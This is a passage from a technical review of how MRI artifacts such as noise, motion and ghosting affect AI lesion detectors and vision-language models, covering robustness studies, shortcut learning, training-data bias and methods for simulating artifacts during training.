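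Faint lesions were also harder to find. In a preprint of the study, *Simulated Diagnostic Performance of Ultra-Low-Field MRI* (2021), the researchers reduced the brightness difference between high-grade gliomas and the surrounding brain, then trained a new network for each level of contrast.

| Share of original contrast | 100% | 80% | 60% | 40% | 20% | 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.87 |

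Even tumors with the same average brightness as the surrounding tissue gave an AUC of 0.87, probably because a large tumor compresses the brain's fluid chambers and pushes the midline to one side, and a network can detect this distortion. A small infarct or microbleed doesn't distort the anatomy, so once an artifact removes its contrast, a network has no other sign of it to detect. Tests on large tumors therefore probably underestimate how much artifacts affect the detection of small lesions.

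The test sets were small. When the researchers combined slices to classify whole patients, the networks identified all 17 patients with lesions, and one network also classified all five healthy people correctly. Five people are far too few to estimate how often noise causes false alarms.

### Vision-language models

Vision-language models answer written questions about images, and people can use general-purpose versions without special medical software. In *Understanding the robustness of vision-language models to medical image artefacts*, Cheng, Ong and colleagues (2025) tested several of them on eye scans, chest X-rays and 200 brain MRI images, half of which showed a tumor. They added noise, motion, bias fields, cropping and rotation at two strengths. "Weak" artifacts left the image readable, and "strong" ones made a diagnosis impossible.

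On the MRI images, weak artifacts lowered the models' average accuracy by only about 3 percent of its original value of 0.645. But accuracy combines missed tumors and false alarms, and one can rise while the other falls. With weak noise, the medical model BiomedCLIP missed many more tumors even though its accuracy rose slightly. The counts below are calculated from its published accuracy and sensitivity.

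| BiomedCLIP on brain MRI | Original images | Weak noise |
|---|---|---|
| Tumors found (of 100) | 95 | 78 |
| False alarms (of 100 healthy images) | 41 | 18 |
| Accuracy | 0.77 | 0.80 |

Noise seems to have made the model less likely to report a tumor in any image, much as raising a threshold would. In a hospital, 17 additional missed tumors could matter far more than 23 fewer false alarms. On chest X-rays, weak noise cut the same model's accuracy from 0.76 to 0.47, which is no better than guessing.

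A weak bias field improved GPT-4o's accuracy on brain tumors by 9 percent. The researchers counted refusals to answer as errors, and they suggest GPT-4o may have refused less often when the image was altered. Cropping improved Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy, probably because it removed empty background and made the tumor fill more of the picture.

When artifacts are strong, a model should report that the image is unreadable. On average, the models did this for only 19 percent of such MRI images. The rate varied widely, and with strong motion artifacts, an early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 83 percent of images while GPT-4o flagged 23 percent.

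The wording of the request also mattered. A later version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 63 percent of very noisy MRI images when it could answer freely, but only 5 percent when the instructions required a one-word diagnosis. A hospital system that accepts only "normal" or "diseased" could therefore suppress these warnings.

Newer or larger models do not always resist artifacts better. Cui and colleagues tested models on questions about many kinds of medical images. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest accuracy on clean images, 67 percent, but lost 36 points on corrupted ones. MedGemma, a smaller medical model, lost only 3 points. *Perceive and Calibrate* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark that includes simulated MRI motion, stripes and wrapped-around anatomy, and reports detailed results for CT images with streaks. On questions with a fixed set of answers, GPT-5 Mini's accuracy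 fell from 79.6 to 78.2 percent, while that of the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell from 73.9 to 60.7 percent. *On the Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models* (Imam, Marew and Yaqub, 2025) also reports severe losses in five medical models across five types of imaging.

Performance fell most on tasks that require an exact location. After Cui and colleagues trained MedGemma 1.5 to draw boxes around regions named in a question, it placed 69 percent of the boxes correctly on clean images and 29 percent on corrupted ones. Scores for written captions barely changed. Those scores are based on how closely the wording matches a reference text, so a fluent caption can score well even if it puts a lesion on the wrong side.

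These models can change their answers even when the image content stays the same, so a changed answer is not always due to an artifact. Khoramfar, Dousti and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Diagnostic Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Visual and Textual Perturbations*, gave four models scans from 90 patients with one of two types of brain tumor. Reversing the order of the slices changed GPT-5.4's diagnosis in 6 percent of patients on contrast-enhanced T1-weighted images and 14 percent on T2-weighted images. For a 27-billion-parameter version of MedGemma, the figures were 24 and 49 percent. If weak ghosting were also to change 14 percent of GPT-5.4's answers on T2-weighted images, the ghosts might have had no special effect. A fair test therefore needs a harmless change, such as reversing the slices, as a control.

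Khoramfar and colleagues also removed every slice that showed the tumor or the swelling around it. The models could answer "unsure," but they still named a tumor type in up to 76 percent of cases. Doctors therefore cannot rely on such a model to answer "unsure" when an artifact hides a lesion completely.

### What a severity level means

The studies set their severity levels in very different ways, so their results cannot be placed on a common scale.

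| Study | How the researchers set severity | Strongest level |
|---|---|---|
| Mielcarz and colleagues | By eye | Pronounced, but with recognizable anatomy |
| Wang, Noll and colleagues | By physical size, such as degrees of rotation | For motion, nodding by up to 45 degrees |
| Cheng and colleagues | By preset program settings | Image impossible to interpret |
| Cui and colleagues | By similarity to the clean image | Similarity of 0.50 to 0.59 |
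| Arnold and colleagues | By matching a real scanner | Only one level |

Levels set by eye may not be evenly spaced. In the first study, the noise setting rises from 0.07 to 0.10 over the first four levels and then jumps to 0.15, so a sudden drop in performance at the fifth level could reflect the larger step. The first three contrast settings brighten the image and the last two darken it, so they do not form a scale.

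Physical units are easier to interpret but can also mislead. A simulation can specify a 45-degree nod, which few patients could make inside a head coil. The size of a movement also doesn't capture its timing, which strongly affects the damage to the image.

Cui and colleagues set the severity of each artifact using the structural similarity index, which compares small patches of two images and equals 1 if they are identical. They adjusted each artifact until the corrupted image's index fell in a target range, such as 0.70 to 0.79 for the third level. This puts different artifacts on the same scale, but the index gives no special weight to the lesion. A bias field that leaves every lesion visible can therefore lower the index much more than a small dark patch that hides a microbleed.

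Simulated motion can also differ from real motion in ways that affect the results. Olsson, Millward and colleagues (2024), in *Simulating rigid head motion artifacts on brain magnitude MRI data*, used scans of 148 volunteers lying still, nodding five times and nodding ten times. They added simulated motion to the still scans with TorchIO, a popular program that Cheng and colleagues also used, and compared these images with the real nodding scans.

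In real scans, image quality fell as the number of nods increased. In TorchIO's standard simulation, which rotates the head at random, quality did not fall steadily with more movements. The simulated images were also too blurred, and software that outlines the brain's cortex scored about 0.15 lower on the Dice scale than it did with real motion. The researchers reduced the average difference to 0.03 by simulating evenly spaced nods and using the scanner's true phase-encoding direction. Testing a model with the standard simulation could therefore make the model look more fragile than it is, and a "stronger" motion setting may not produce worse images.

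Even the improved simulation did not reproduce how much scans vary between real people. The volunteers all received the same instructions, but some of their scans were far more damaged than others. Most simulations also add one artifact at a time, whereas a scan of a restless patient in a noisy scanner may contain several.

Few tests show how sensitivity and specificity each change as an artifact gets stronger. Wang, Noll and colleagues calculated both but published only Dice scores, which do not distinguish missed tumor tissue from false marks. *Generalizable automated ischaemic stroke lesion segmentation with vision transformers* (2025) has a more useful design. It tested segmentation on DWI scans corrupted with bias fields, ringing and noise, up to the point where most images would become uninterpretable. It separately counted false marks on scans without an infarct, where susceptibility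 artifacts can look like real lesions. A test that combined the two, adding increasingly strong artifacts to scans with and without lesions, would show which kind of error increases first.

None of these studies directly simulates a faulty coil element. An accurate simulation needs the separate signal from each element, but public collections usually contain only finished images, in which the scanner has already combined those signals. The closest substitute is the uneven brightness that Wang, Noll and colleagues added near the receiving coils. Their method rescales the brightness of the finished image, so it dims the noise along with the signal, whereas a dead element weakens only the signal. A model could therefore do well on these images and still miss small lesions next to a dead element.

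## Why models trained on clean scans take artifacts for lesions

A lesion model learns what a bleed or an infarct looks like entirely from scans on which experts have marked the lesions. Training adjusts the model until its scores match those marks as closely as possible. If nearly every dark spot in the training scans is a bleed, the model does best by treating all dark spots as bleeds. In a hospital where many dark spots are artifacts, the same rule produces false alarms.

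### How the training mix sets the score

Bayes' rule gives the chance that a spot with a certain appearance, $x$, is a lesion. If every spot is either a lesion or an artifact, the rule is

$$P(\text{lesion}\mid x)=\frac{P(x\mid\text{lesion})\,P(\text{lesion})}{P(x\mid\text{lesion})\,P(\text{lesion})+P(x\mid\text{artifact})\,P(\text{artifact})}$$

Here $P(x\mid\text{lesion})$ is the share of lesions that look like $x$, and $P(\text{lesion})$ is the share of all spots that are lesions. The terms for artifacts work the same way.

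In an invented example, the training scans contain 500 lesion spots and 5 artifact spots that look exactly alike. Because appearance can't distinguish them, the chance that a spot is a lesion depends only on how many of each there are. In the training scans, that chance is 500/505, or 99 percent. If a hospital's scans contain 500 lesion spots and 300 of these artifact spots, it falls to 500/800, or 62.5 percent.

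Training pushes the model's score toward the first figure. Most models learn by minimizing a loss, a number that grows as the scores move away from the correct answers. If the model gives every one of these spots the same score $p$, a common loss, called cross-entropy, is

$$L(p)=-500\ln p-5\ln(1-p)$$

This is lowest when $p$ = 500/505. The trained model therefore scores each spot 0.99, and it does the same in the hospital because the spots look the same there. But 37.5 percent of its flags are wrong in the hospital, compared with 1 percent in the training scans.

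An ordinary test would not reveal the problem. If the developers set aside a fifth of their scans for testing, those scans would contain about 100 of the lesion spots and one artifact spot. A model that flagged every spot would raise only one false alarm in about 101 flags, which would look excellent.

A hospital that knows what share of its spots are lesions rather than artifacts can correct the model's scores. The odds that a spot is a lesion are 100 to 1 in the training scans and 5 to 3 in the hospital, so the hospital converts each score to odds, divides by 60, and converts the result back to a score. A score of 0.99 becomes 0.625, and a score of 0.90 for a less typical spot becomes 0.13. The correction is valid only if lesions and artifacts each look the same as they did in training and only their relative numbers have changed. That would not be true if a new scanner produced a new kind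 of artifact.

### When more examples help

When an artifact and a lesion have the same brightness values in every image the model receives, more training examples can only correct the model's estimate of how likely such a spot is to be a lesion. With 295 more artifact spots in the training scans, the model would give the hospital's 500 lesions and 300 artifacts the same score, 0.625. A threshold below that score would flag all the artifacts, and a threshold above it would miss all the lesions. The model would need new information to separate them, such as another image type.

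Many artifacts leave a clue, such as the faint bands that line up with a ghost. In the invented example, suppose such a band appears next to 80 percent of the artifact spots but only 1 percent of the lesion spots.

| Invented example | Lesion spots | Artifact spots | Chance of a lesion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training scans, band | 5 | 4 | 56% |
| Training scans, no band | 495 | 1 | 99.8% |
| Hospital scans, band | 5 | 240 | 2% |
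| Hospital scans, no band | 495 | 60 | 89% |

In the hospital, a model that dismissed spots with a band would avoid 240 of the 300 false alarms and miss only five lesions. But in the training scans, a spot with a band is slightly more likely to be a lesion than an artifact, so even a model that had learned these probabilities perfectly would flag it at a threshold of 0.5.

The training mix also does little to teach the model the clue. Taking the band into account lowers the total loss by about 15 with the training mix, compared with about 315 with the hospital mix. In practice, the loss also includes a very large number of other voxels, so a reduction of 15 may have little effect. And with only four examples of an artifact with a band, a large network might memorize those four spots or pick up a coincidence, such as all of them coming from the same scanner.

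Developers can give rare examples more weight in the loss. Counting each of the five artifact spots 60 times would reproduce the hospital's mix and correct the probabilities. But the model would still have trained on only five artifacts, and might misclassify one that looked a little different.

### How training scans end up cleaner than hospital scans

Researchers often inspect scans and discard the poor ones. *Accuracy of MRI Classification Algorithms in a Tertiary Memory Center* (2020), a test of dementia software on 282 patients, left out six (2 percent) because of missing slices or strong motion artifacts. When developers clean a training set this way, even a small exclusion can remove most of the examples that would help a model learn to recognize artifacts, because the discarded scans are the ones with the worst artifacts.

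Another study of dementia software, *Applying Automated MR-Based Diagnostic Methods to the Memory Clinic*, notes that earlier research often excluded lower-quality scans. Doctors can interpret scans despite some artifacts, but the effect of artifacts on software remained largely unexplored. The study also notes that the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), a major source of research scans, recruited people who resembled clinical trial participants. ADNI left out patients with conditions such as stroke and Parkinson's disease, some of whom probably find it hard to lie still during a scan.

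Routine scans are much more varied. Some hospital groups now pool the records of millions of patients in clinical data warehouses, which hold too many scans to grade by hand. *Automated MRI Quality Assessment of Brain T1-weighted MRI in Clinical Data Warehouses* (2024) reports that image quality in these warehouses differs greatly from that of research scans, and that a significant proportion of the images are unusable.

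In prostate MRI, careful patient preparation also makes training scans cleaner. In *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Model*, Hu, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained a cancer detector on four-fifths of a public collection of 1,500 scans from three Dutch centers. Wang and colleagues apparently used the same collection for their model, which even mild rectal artifacts disrupted. The Dutch centers gave patients drugs to calm the bowel and used rectal catheters to reduce distension. At the three hospitals where Hu, Guo and colleagues tested their detector, 652 of 2,203 men had visible rectal artifacts, which were severe in 198.

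Two of the three hospitals had asked the men to take only clear fluids for eight hours and to empty their rectums before the scan. The third did not prepare them. A version of the detector with no special training against artifacts reached AUCs of 0.83 and 0.88 at the first two hospitals and 0.72 at the third. The patients' ages and cancer rates also differed between hospitals, so preparation may not explain the whole gap.

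Preparation does not remove all gas, so the Dutch scans probably contain some artifacts. But according to Hu, Guo and colleagues, most earlier deep-learning studies of prostate MRI excluded images with visible artifacts from their training sets.

Krag and colleagues suggested that clean training data might explain the stroke tool's errors in the Danish study, but they did not test this. They ran only one version of the tool and reported no quality grades for the scans Cerebriu used to train it. The training set had 1,305 scans from five partner hospitals in Brazil, India, Ukraine and the United States, and 1,763 from two public research collections, BraTS19 and ISLES22. The public collections focus on tumors and infarcts, so the tool probably learned little from them about bleeds, the label on which it made the most extra errors when patients moved.

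### Artifacts as a sign of disease

Leaving artifacts in the training scans can cause a different problem if the artifacts are more common in sick patients. In the Danish study, 11 percent of patients with a fresh infarct had motion artifacts, compared with 6 percent of those without one. Of the patients with motion artifacts, 40 percent had an infarct, compared with 27 percent of the rest. A model trained on such scans could lower its loss by raising the infarct score of every blurred scan, wherever the blur was. It would then raise false alarms in patients without infarcts who moved, and miss more infarcts in patients who lay still.

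Machine-learning researchers call this shortcut learning, or the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language. Motion would be a weak shortcut in the Danish data, because 193 of the 216 patients with an infarct had no agreed motion artifacts, and the study doesn't show that the tool used it. The risk is probably greater for models that give one label to the whole scan, because blur elsewhere in the image is less useful for outlining an infarct.

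In dementia research, shortcuts have made models look far more accurate than they were. *Evaluation of MRI-based machine learning approaches for computer-aided diagnosis of dementia* (2023) used scans from 39 hospitals in the Paris area. When image quality and the use of contrast agent were unevenly distributed in the training set, the two factors together raised balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, by more than 17 percentage points. Guessing gives 50 percent, so this increase could be most of a model's apparent skill. Once the researchers removed the imbalance, performance was very poor.

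The 17 points combine the effects of image quality and contrast agent, so artifacts alone may account for only a small part of them. But the result shows why adding unfiltered hospital scans to a training set may not prevent false alarms. Motion artifacts would be unrelated to disease if, for example, 10 percent of both sick and healthy patients had them, but when the shares differ, the model can learn to use motion as evidence. A test set from the same hospital will usually contain the same imbalance, so relying on motion will improve the model's score there too.

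Discarding poor scans also changes the mix of patients. Removing every scan with agreed motion from the Danish data would exclude a larger share of patients with an infarct than of patients without one, and the excluded patients would be older than average.

### Detectors trained only on normal scans

Some lesion detectors learn only from normal scans and flag whatever differs from them. This approach, known as unsupervised anomaly detection, could find rare diseases for which few labeled scans exist. But it cannot by itself distinguish a lesion from an artifact, because the training scans contain neither.

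In *IterMask3D*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained such a detector on brain scans that were free of major disease and artifacts and came from research volunteers with normal cognition. During training, they covered random regions of each scan with noise, and a network learned to fill them in. The network also received a version of the scan that kept edges and fine texture but not the broad patterns of brightness.

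To examine a new scan, the program first covers the whole brain and lets the network reconstruct it. It then compares the reconstruction with the real scan and uncovers the voxels where the two nearly agree. Those voxels help the network to reconstruct the rest more accurately in the next round. In each round, the rule for a voxel at position $r$ is

$$m_{t+1}(r)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } e_t(r)<\tau\\ 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

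where $e_t(r)$ is the reconstruction error in round $t$, $\tau$ is the threshold, and a value of 1 means that the voxel stays covered. The program stops when the covered region shrinks by less than 1 percent in a round, and it reports what remains as abnormal.

The program sets a different error threshold, $\tau$, for each scan. It shrinks the covered region by 1 percent of the brain's volume at a time and records the threshold that each step requires. This threshold rises slowly while the program uncovers normal tissue, then climbs steeply when the program reaches something that the network cannot reconstruct. The program sets $\tau$ at the start of the steep climb. The procedure is the same whether the region is a tumor, an infarct or the shadow of a metal implant.

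The detector picked up both artifacts and lesions. It separated scans of 16 patients with real artifacts from normal scans with an AUC of 0.997. Most of these artifacts came from metal in devices such as shunt valves and cochlear implants. The same method outlined brain tumors on FLAIR with a Dice score of 0.70. It did worse on stroke lesions, with a Dice score of 0.31, and on average only 30 percent of the voxels it marked belonged to the lesion.

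The AUC for artifacts may be too high. All 16 affected scans came from the researchers' partner hospital, while the normal scans came from two research collections, so the detector could have picked up differences between scanners as well as the artifacts. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that such differences also cause reconstruction errors, and that the detector can miss a faint lesion if the errors it causes are no larger than these.

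They also compared their method with a denoising autoencoder, a network that learns to remove added noise and then treats lesions as noise. Its standard training noise only brightens the image. On individual slices, this network outlined tumors well on FLAIR images, where they look bright (Dice score 0.80), but poorly on T1-weighted images, where they look dark (0.30). Training with noise that darkened the image raised the T1-weighted score to 0.48. On scans with metal artifacts, the standard version marked the bright rim but missed the dark area where the signal had disappeared. The areas it flagged thus depended on the training noise that the developers had chosen.

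Anomaly detectors are also sensitive to mistakes in the set of normal scans they train on. In *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in 3D Brain MRI Using Deep Learning*, Behrendt, Bengs and colleagues (2022) trained an autoencoder on scans of 600 healthy brains. This network compresses each scan into 512 numbers and rebuilds the scan from them. They then added brain tumor scans to the training set as if they were healthy and measured how well the network could still identify other patients with tumors.

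| Tumor scans added to the healthy training set | None | 3% | 6% | 12% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC for detecting tumors | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.80 |

The network learned to rebuild tumors along with healthy tissue, so the tumors no longer stood out. Artifacts in the training set would probably have a similar effect. If developers added lesion-free scans with ghosting, the detector would raise fewer false alarms about ghosts, but it might also overlook lesions that resemble them.

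Behrendt and colleagues also tried removing the scans with the largest reconstruction errors during training. This improved detection when 6 or 12 percent of tumor scans had been added, but it also discarded healthy brains that looked unusual. Automatic filtering, like exclusion by eye, can therefore make a training set too uniform.

### Experiments that changed the training scans

The most direct way to test whether training data cause an error is to train the same model on different sets of scans. Rauschecker, Gleason and Nedelec (2022) did this in *Interinstitutional Portability of a Deep Learning Brain MRI Lesion Segmentation Algorithm*, with a U-Net that outlines lesions on FLAIR. They trained it on 293 patients from one institution and tested it on 51 patients with 17 diseases at another. The median Dice score was 0.76 at the first institution and 0.70 at the second.

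At the first institution, 97 percent of the FLAIR images were two-dimensional and most came from Siemens scanners. At the second, 78 percent were three-dimensional and most came from GE scanners. The researchers tried several ways to recover the lost accuracy.

| Training patients | Median Dice score at the second institution |
|---|---|
| 293 from the first institution | 0.70 |
| The same 293, plus 483 with brain tumors | 0.72 or 0.73 (the paper gives both) |
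| The same 293, plus 34 with varied diseases from the second institution | 0.77 |
| Only the 34 from the second institution | 0.74 |

Adding 34 varied cases helped more than adding 483 tumor cases, even though 198 of the tumor cases also came from the second institution. The added scans therefore had to come from that institution and show the range of diseases the model would encounter there. The additional cases did not significantly change the score at the first institution, which was 0.75 afterwards.

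This experiment supports the general argument about training data but provides little evidence about artifacts. Rauschecker and colleagues excluded patients whose scans had too many artifacts for a diagnosis, and varied the mix of hospitals and diseases but not the number of artifacts. The Dice score also doesn't directly count false alarms.

*The Effect of Tissue Detection on False Positives of Diffusion-Based Artifact Detection* (Moutselos and Maglogiannis, 2026) measured false alarms on microscope slides. The study used a network that learns what clean tissue looks like and flags anything else as an artifact, such as a fold, an air bubble or marker ink. Unlike a lesion detector that mistakes artifacts for lesions, this network raises a false alarm when it flags normal tissue. Before training, a simple program selects the parts of each slide that contain tissue, and developers usually assume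 that this step doesn't affect the result.

The program had been discarding normal tissue with large clear spaces, such as fat and the air sacs of the lung, because it classified the spaces as empty glass. The network's training data therefore included little of this tissue, and the network flagged it on new slides. When the researchers switched to a program that recognizes tissue by its texture, the share of clean tissue wrongly flagged fell from 10.2% to 1.6%, and the network still detected real artifacts about as well as before.

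The new training set was also larger, with 2,969 image patches instead of 2,185. To check whether size explained the improvement, the researchers removed patches with marker ink from both sets, then cut the new set to the size of the old one. The false-positive share was then 0.013, so the improvement came from the kinds of tissue in the new set. Removing the marker ink alone made no difference.

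The main result comes from only four clean slides. The largest improvement was on a slide of fatty breast tissue, where the false-positive share fell from 0.470 to 0.068. The effect was much smaller elsewhere. On 55 clean images from other centers, the share fell from 0.226 to 0.177, which the researchers do not consider confirmed. With a different type of detector, the share fell from 0.106 to 0.090. A training set that reduces one model's false alarms may therefore do little for another model or another hospital.

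The closest test of whether training on clean scans causes errors found almost no effect. Brock, Markale and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of dominant sequence artifacts on generative AI for virtual contrast-enhancement*, trained two versions of a network that predicts what a breast MRI would look like after an injection of contrast agent. They trained one on every slice and the other without the 11 percent of slices that had severe DWI artifacts. They tested both on the same 216 examinations, including those with artifacts.

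The version trained only on clean slices produced images slightly more similar to the real ones, with a structural similarity index of 0.849 against 0.843. The two versions did not differ significantly on measures of how they showed 61 lesions. Two of three readers more often preferred the lesions from the version trained on all slices, by 31 cases to 13 and 28 to 18, while the third had no preference. The readers often disagreed, so their preferences are weak evidence that artifacts in the training data helped.

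The "clean" training set still contained many artifacts, however, because the researchers removed only the slices with severe ones, and about 36 percent of all slices had moderate artifacts. Both versions of the network therefore had many chances to learn how artifacts look. The artifact grades came from a separate network that was only about 60 percent accurate. The task also differs from lesion detection, since the network produces an image and does not decide whether a spot is disease. Severe artifacts still mattered when the trained networks were used, as strong signal loss in the DWI scans was associated with larger errors around lesions.

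## How artifacts are added to training scans

To help a model cope with artifacts, developers could collect more scans that contain them, ideally with a clean scan of the same patient for comparison. *Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of AI-driven MRI Motion Artifact Detection and Correction* (2025) notes that such pairs take a lot of time and money to acquire. A cheaper method is artifact augmentation, in which developers add simulated artifacts during training to scans that experts have already labeled.

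### The basic algorithm

Each training step has four parts:

1. The program loads a scan and its lesion label.
2. It decides at random whether to corrupt the scan and, if so, draws an artifact type and a severity.
3. It applies the artifact to the image and leaves the label unchanged.
4. The model scores the corrupted image, and training adjusts the model to bring its scores closer to the label.

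In symbols, training looks for the model settings $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{a,s}\Big[L\big(f_\theta(T_{a,s}(x)),\,y\big)\Big]$$

where $x$ is a scan, $y$ is its label, $T_{a,s}$ adds artifact $a$ at severity $s$, $f_\theta$ is the model and $L$ is the loss. The two $\mathbb{E}$ symbols stand for averages, one over the training scans and one over the random draws.

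The program makes a new random choice each time it loads a scan. If it adds an artifact half the time and chooses evenly among five types, a model that sees each scan 300 times gets the clean version about 150 times and about 30 different versions with each type of artifact.

Whether a scan's label should change along with the image depends on the type of transform. *TorchIO*, a free toolkit described by Pérez-García, Sparks and Ourselin (2020), leaves the label alone for intensity transforms, such as noise or ghosting, because they change only the brightness values. It applies spatial transforms, such as rotation, to both the scan and the label because they move the anatomy.

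When the program adds a dark patch to healthy tissue, the patch is labeled "no lesion," so the model gets another example of an artifact. The program also adds artifacts at random, regardless of diagnosis, which makes motion a less reliable shortcut for predicting the diagnosis. In the Danish stroke study, motion artifacts were 1.8 times as common in patients with an infarct as in the others. If developers added realistic motion to a random half of all these scans, about 56 percent of scans with an infarct and 53 percent of the others would show motion, a ratio of 1.05. Olsson and colleagues report that they are using simulated motion to even out such differences between healthy people and people with Alzheimer's disease in the ADNI collection.

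When a program adds several artifacts to one scan, the order matters. *A Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Model for Decoupling Sources of MRI Image Quality* (2020) adds spikes, then noise, and then removes the outer part of k-space, which blurs the image. *Domain-randomized deep learning for neuroimage analysis* (2025) blurs the image before adding noise, because blurring afterwards would smooth the noise too. The first order suits blur that occurs because the scanner skips the outer part of k-space, which removes the noise there as well as the signal. The second suits blur from patient motion, which leaves the noise as grainy as before.

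### When the label no longer fits the image

If an added artifact erases the lesion, training teaches the model to report a lesion that is no longer visible, because the label still describes the patient and the model receives only the image.

In a hypothetical training set, severe motion makes some scans unreadable, and 40 percent of those scans are labeled "bleed." The model cannot tell these scans apart, so it minimizes its loss by scoring each one 0.40. At a threshold of 0.5, it would miss every bleed in an unreadable scan. If the developers had added enough bleeds that 60 percent of the unreadable scans had one, the best score would be 0.60 and the model would flag every unreadable scan. A segmentation model might learn to outline lesions where they are most common, whether or not the image shows one.

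Default settings can be strong enough to cause this problem. According to TorchIO's *Augmentation* guide, the toolkit draws a noise level between 0 and 0.25. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, three in five draws exceed 0.10, the contrast of a faint lesion. The strongest noise reduces that lesion's contrast-to-noise ratio to 0.4 in a single voxel. The same noise would be invisible on images with values up to 1,000, so developers have to check the settings against their own brightness scale. The default k-space spike is one to three times the largest value in k-space, so even the weakest default spike is about as strong as the strongest spike Mielcarz and colleagues tested. In an image with an average brightness of 0.20, that weakest spike adds stripes of 0.20, twice the faint lesion's contrast.

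The simplest way to keep added artifacts from hiding lesions is to limit how severe the artifacts are. In *Simultaneous Image Quality Improvement and Artefacts Correction in Accelerated MRI* (2025), the strongest noise halves the signal-to-noise ratio. A lesion with a contrast-to-noise ratio of 5 would still have about 2.5, but one that started at 1.5 would nearly vanish. A developer could instead measure each lesion's contrast-to-noise ratio after adding the artifact and leave the lesion out of the loss if the ratio is too low. Changing the lesion's label to "no lesion" would be worse, because the model would learn that a very noisy scan means a healthy patient.

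Another solution is to use models that read several image types. *Hetero-modal learning and corruption-resistant hetero-modal inference* (2026) trains models to outline strokes and white matter lesions while some of the image types are missing or corrupted. When the program selects an image for removal, there is a 50 percent chance that it corrupts the image instead. It picks one of eight corruptions, such as extreme blur or almost no contrast, and applies it to the whole image or to between 3 and 10 patches, each 40 to 80 voxels wide. The corruption can make the image useless, but the label remains fair if another image type still shows the lesion. If a fresh infarct appears only on DWI, corrupting that scan could make the infarct impossible to outline.

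### Simulating a moving head

A program can add noise to a scan in a single operation, but to add motion artifacts it must simulate the scanning process. *MRI k-Space Motion Artefact Augmentation* (Shaw, Sudre and colleagues, 2019) introduced the method that TorchIO follows, and their later paper, *A k-Space Model of Movement Artefacts* (2020), describes it in full.

The program first generates a random path for the head, made up of separate movements. Each movement has rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to 10 millimeters in either direction along three axes. Small movements are more common than large ones. Each happens at a random moment, and the head stays still between them.

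For each position, the program moves the clean image accordingly and calculates the k-space of the result. It keeps only the part that the scanner would have collected while the head was in that position. Together, the pieces fill one k-space grid, and an inverse Fourier transform turns it into the corrupted image:

$$I_{\text{motion}}=\left|\,F^{-1}\!\left(\sum_{i=0}^{N} M_i\cdot F(A_i I_0)\right)\right|$$

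Here $I_0$ is the clean image, $A_i$ moves the head to position $i$, $F$ is the Fourier transform, and $M_i$ is 1 for the k-space cells collected with the head in that position and 0 for the others.

This procedure can move a lesion away from its label. Suppose the head shifts by 8 millimeters early in the scan, and 90 percent of the signal comes from after the shift. The lesion then appears about 8 millimeters from the expert's outline, so the label of a 4-millimeter lesion covers healthy tissue. Shaw and colleagues prevent this by subtracting the average head position, weighted by how much each position contributes to the image. Here the average is 7.2 millimeters, so the two positions change from 0 and 8 millimeters to −7.2 and 0.8, and most of the signal now comes from a position within a millimeter of the labeled one.

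The correction cannot help if the head spends half the scan in one position and half in another far from it. Shaw and colleagues acknowledge that no single outline is correct in this case, and that any correct answer must express uncertainty.

Simulating movement is slow because the program transforms the whole 3D image for every position. One corrupted scan took about 30 seconds on an ordinary processor. For one experiment, the researchers made 15 corrupted versions of each of 272 scans, which would take about 34 hours at that speed. Developers can prepare the corrupted scans before training. TorchIO also reduces computing time by simulating only two movements by default, with rotations of up to 10 degrees and shifts of up to 10 millimeters.

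Shaw and colleagues note that patients make some movements more often than others, such as nodding when they swallow, and that their method leaves out movements that change the shape of the tissue. *Motion correction in MRI using deep learning* (2022) instead started from measured movements. It derived 42 head paths from movements that a scanner had tracked during functional MRI, which records brain activity. The original movements were smaller than 2 millimeters and 2 degrees, so the researchers multiplied them by eight. The paths kept a natural rhythm, but nobody had moved that far, and a restless patient's movements may not simply be larger versions of a calm patient's.

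A faster method changes k-space directly, without moving the image. *ROI-SSIM guided framework for 3D knee MRI reconstruction under artifact degradation* shifts the phase, or starting point, of the stripe patterns on 10 to 20 percent of the k-space lines. The shifts follow a wave with an amplitude between 0.5 and 2 radians. Real movement shifts the phase of fine patterns more than that of broad ones. This method has the same limit for both, so it probably disturbs the center of k-space, which holds the broad patterns, too much compared with the edges.

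### What finished images leave out

All of these methods would be more accurate if they started from the scanner's raw data, but hospitals rarely keep it. *Synthesizing Complex-Valued Multicoil MRI Data from Magnitude-Only Images* explains that clinical archives usually store only magnitude images, which show the size of the signal at each point. These images lack the signal's phase (its position in the wave cycle) and the separate signal from each coil element.

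A program can still apply a Fourier transform to a magnitude image, but the result differs from the k-space that the scanner measured. Because the image contains no phase, each cell in the calculated grid mirrors the one on the opposite side of the center. In a real scan, uneven magnetic fields give different tissues different phases, which breaks this symmetry. The same head movement can therefore produce somewhat different artifacts in the simulation and in the scanner.

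To save time, many scanners skip some k-space lines and fill them in afterwards. One such method, GRAPPA, estimates the missing lines from the measured ones, using weights that depend on the sensitivity of each coil element across the head. If the head moves, the weights may no longer fit, and the estimated lines then add further errors. Magnitude images lack the separate coil data, so a simulation based on them also cannot reproduce this effect, as Olsson and colleagues note.

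*MoSAIK* (2026) simulated a million examples of motion from the raw data of 53 motion-free scans to train a network that estimates how the head moved. The simulation used the separate coil signals and the real timing of the scan. But 53 scans contain few different brains, and probably far fewer kinds of lesions than a hospital archive. Developers of lesion detectors may have to choose between realistic artifacts on a few scans and less realistic ones on thousands.

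### Simulated and real nods compared

Olsson and colleagues used magnitude images to simulate nodding in two ways, and compared the results with the real motion of 148 volunteers, who nodded five or ten times during a scan. The scans came from MR-ART, a public collection.

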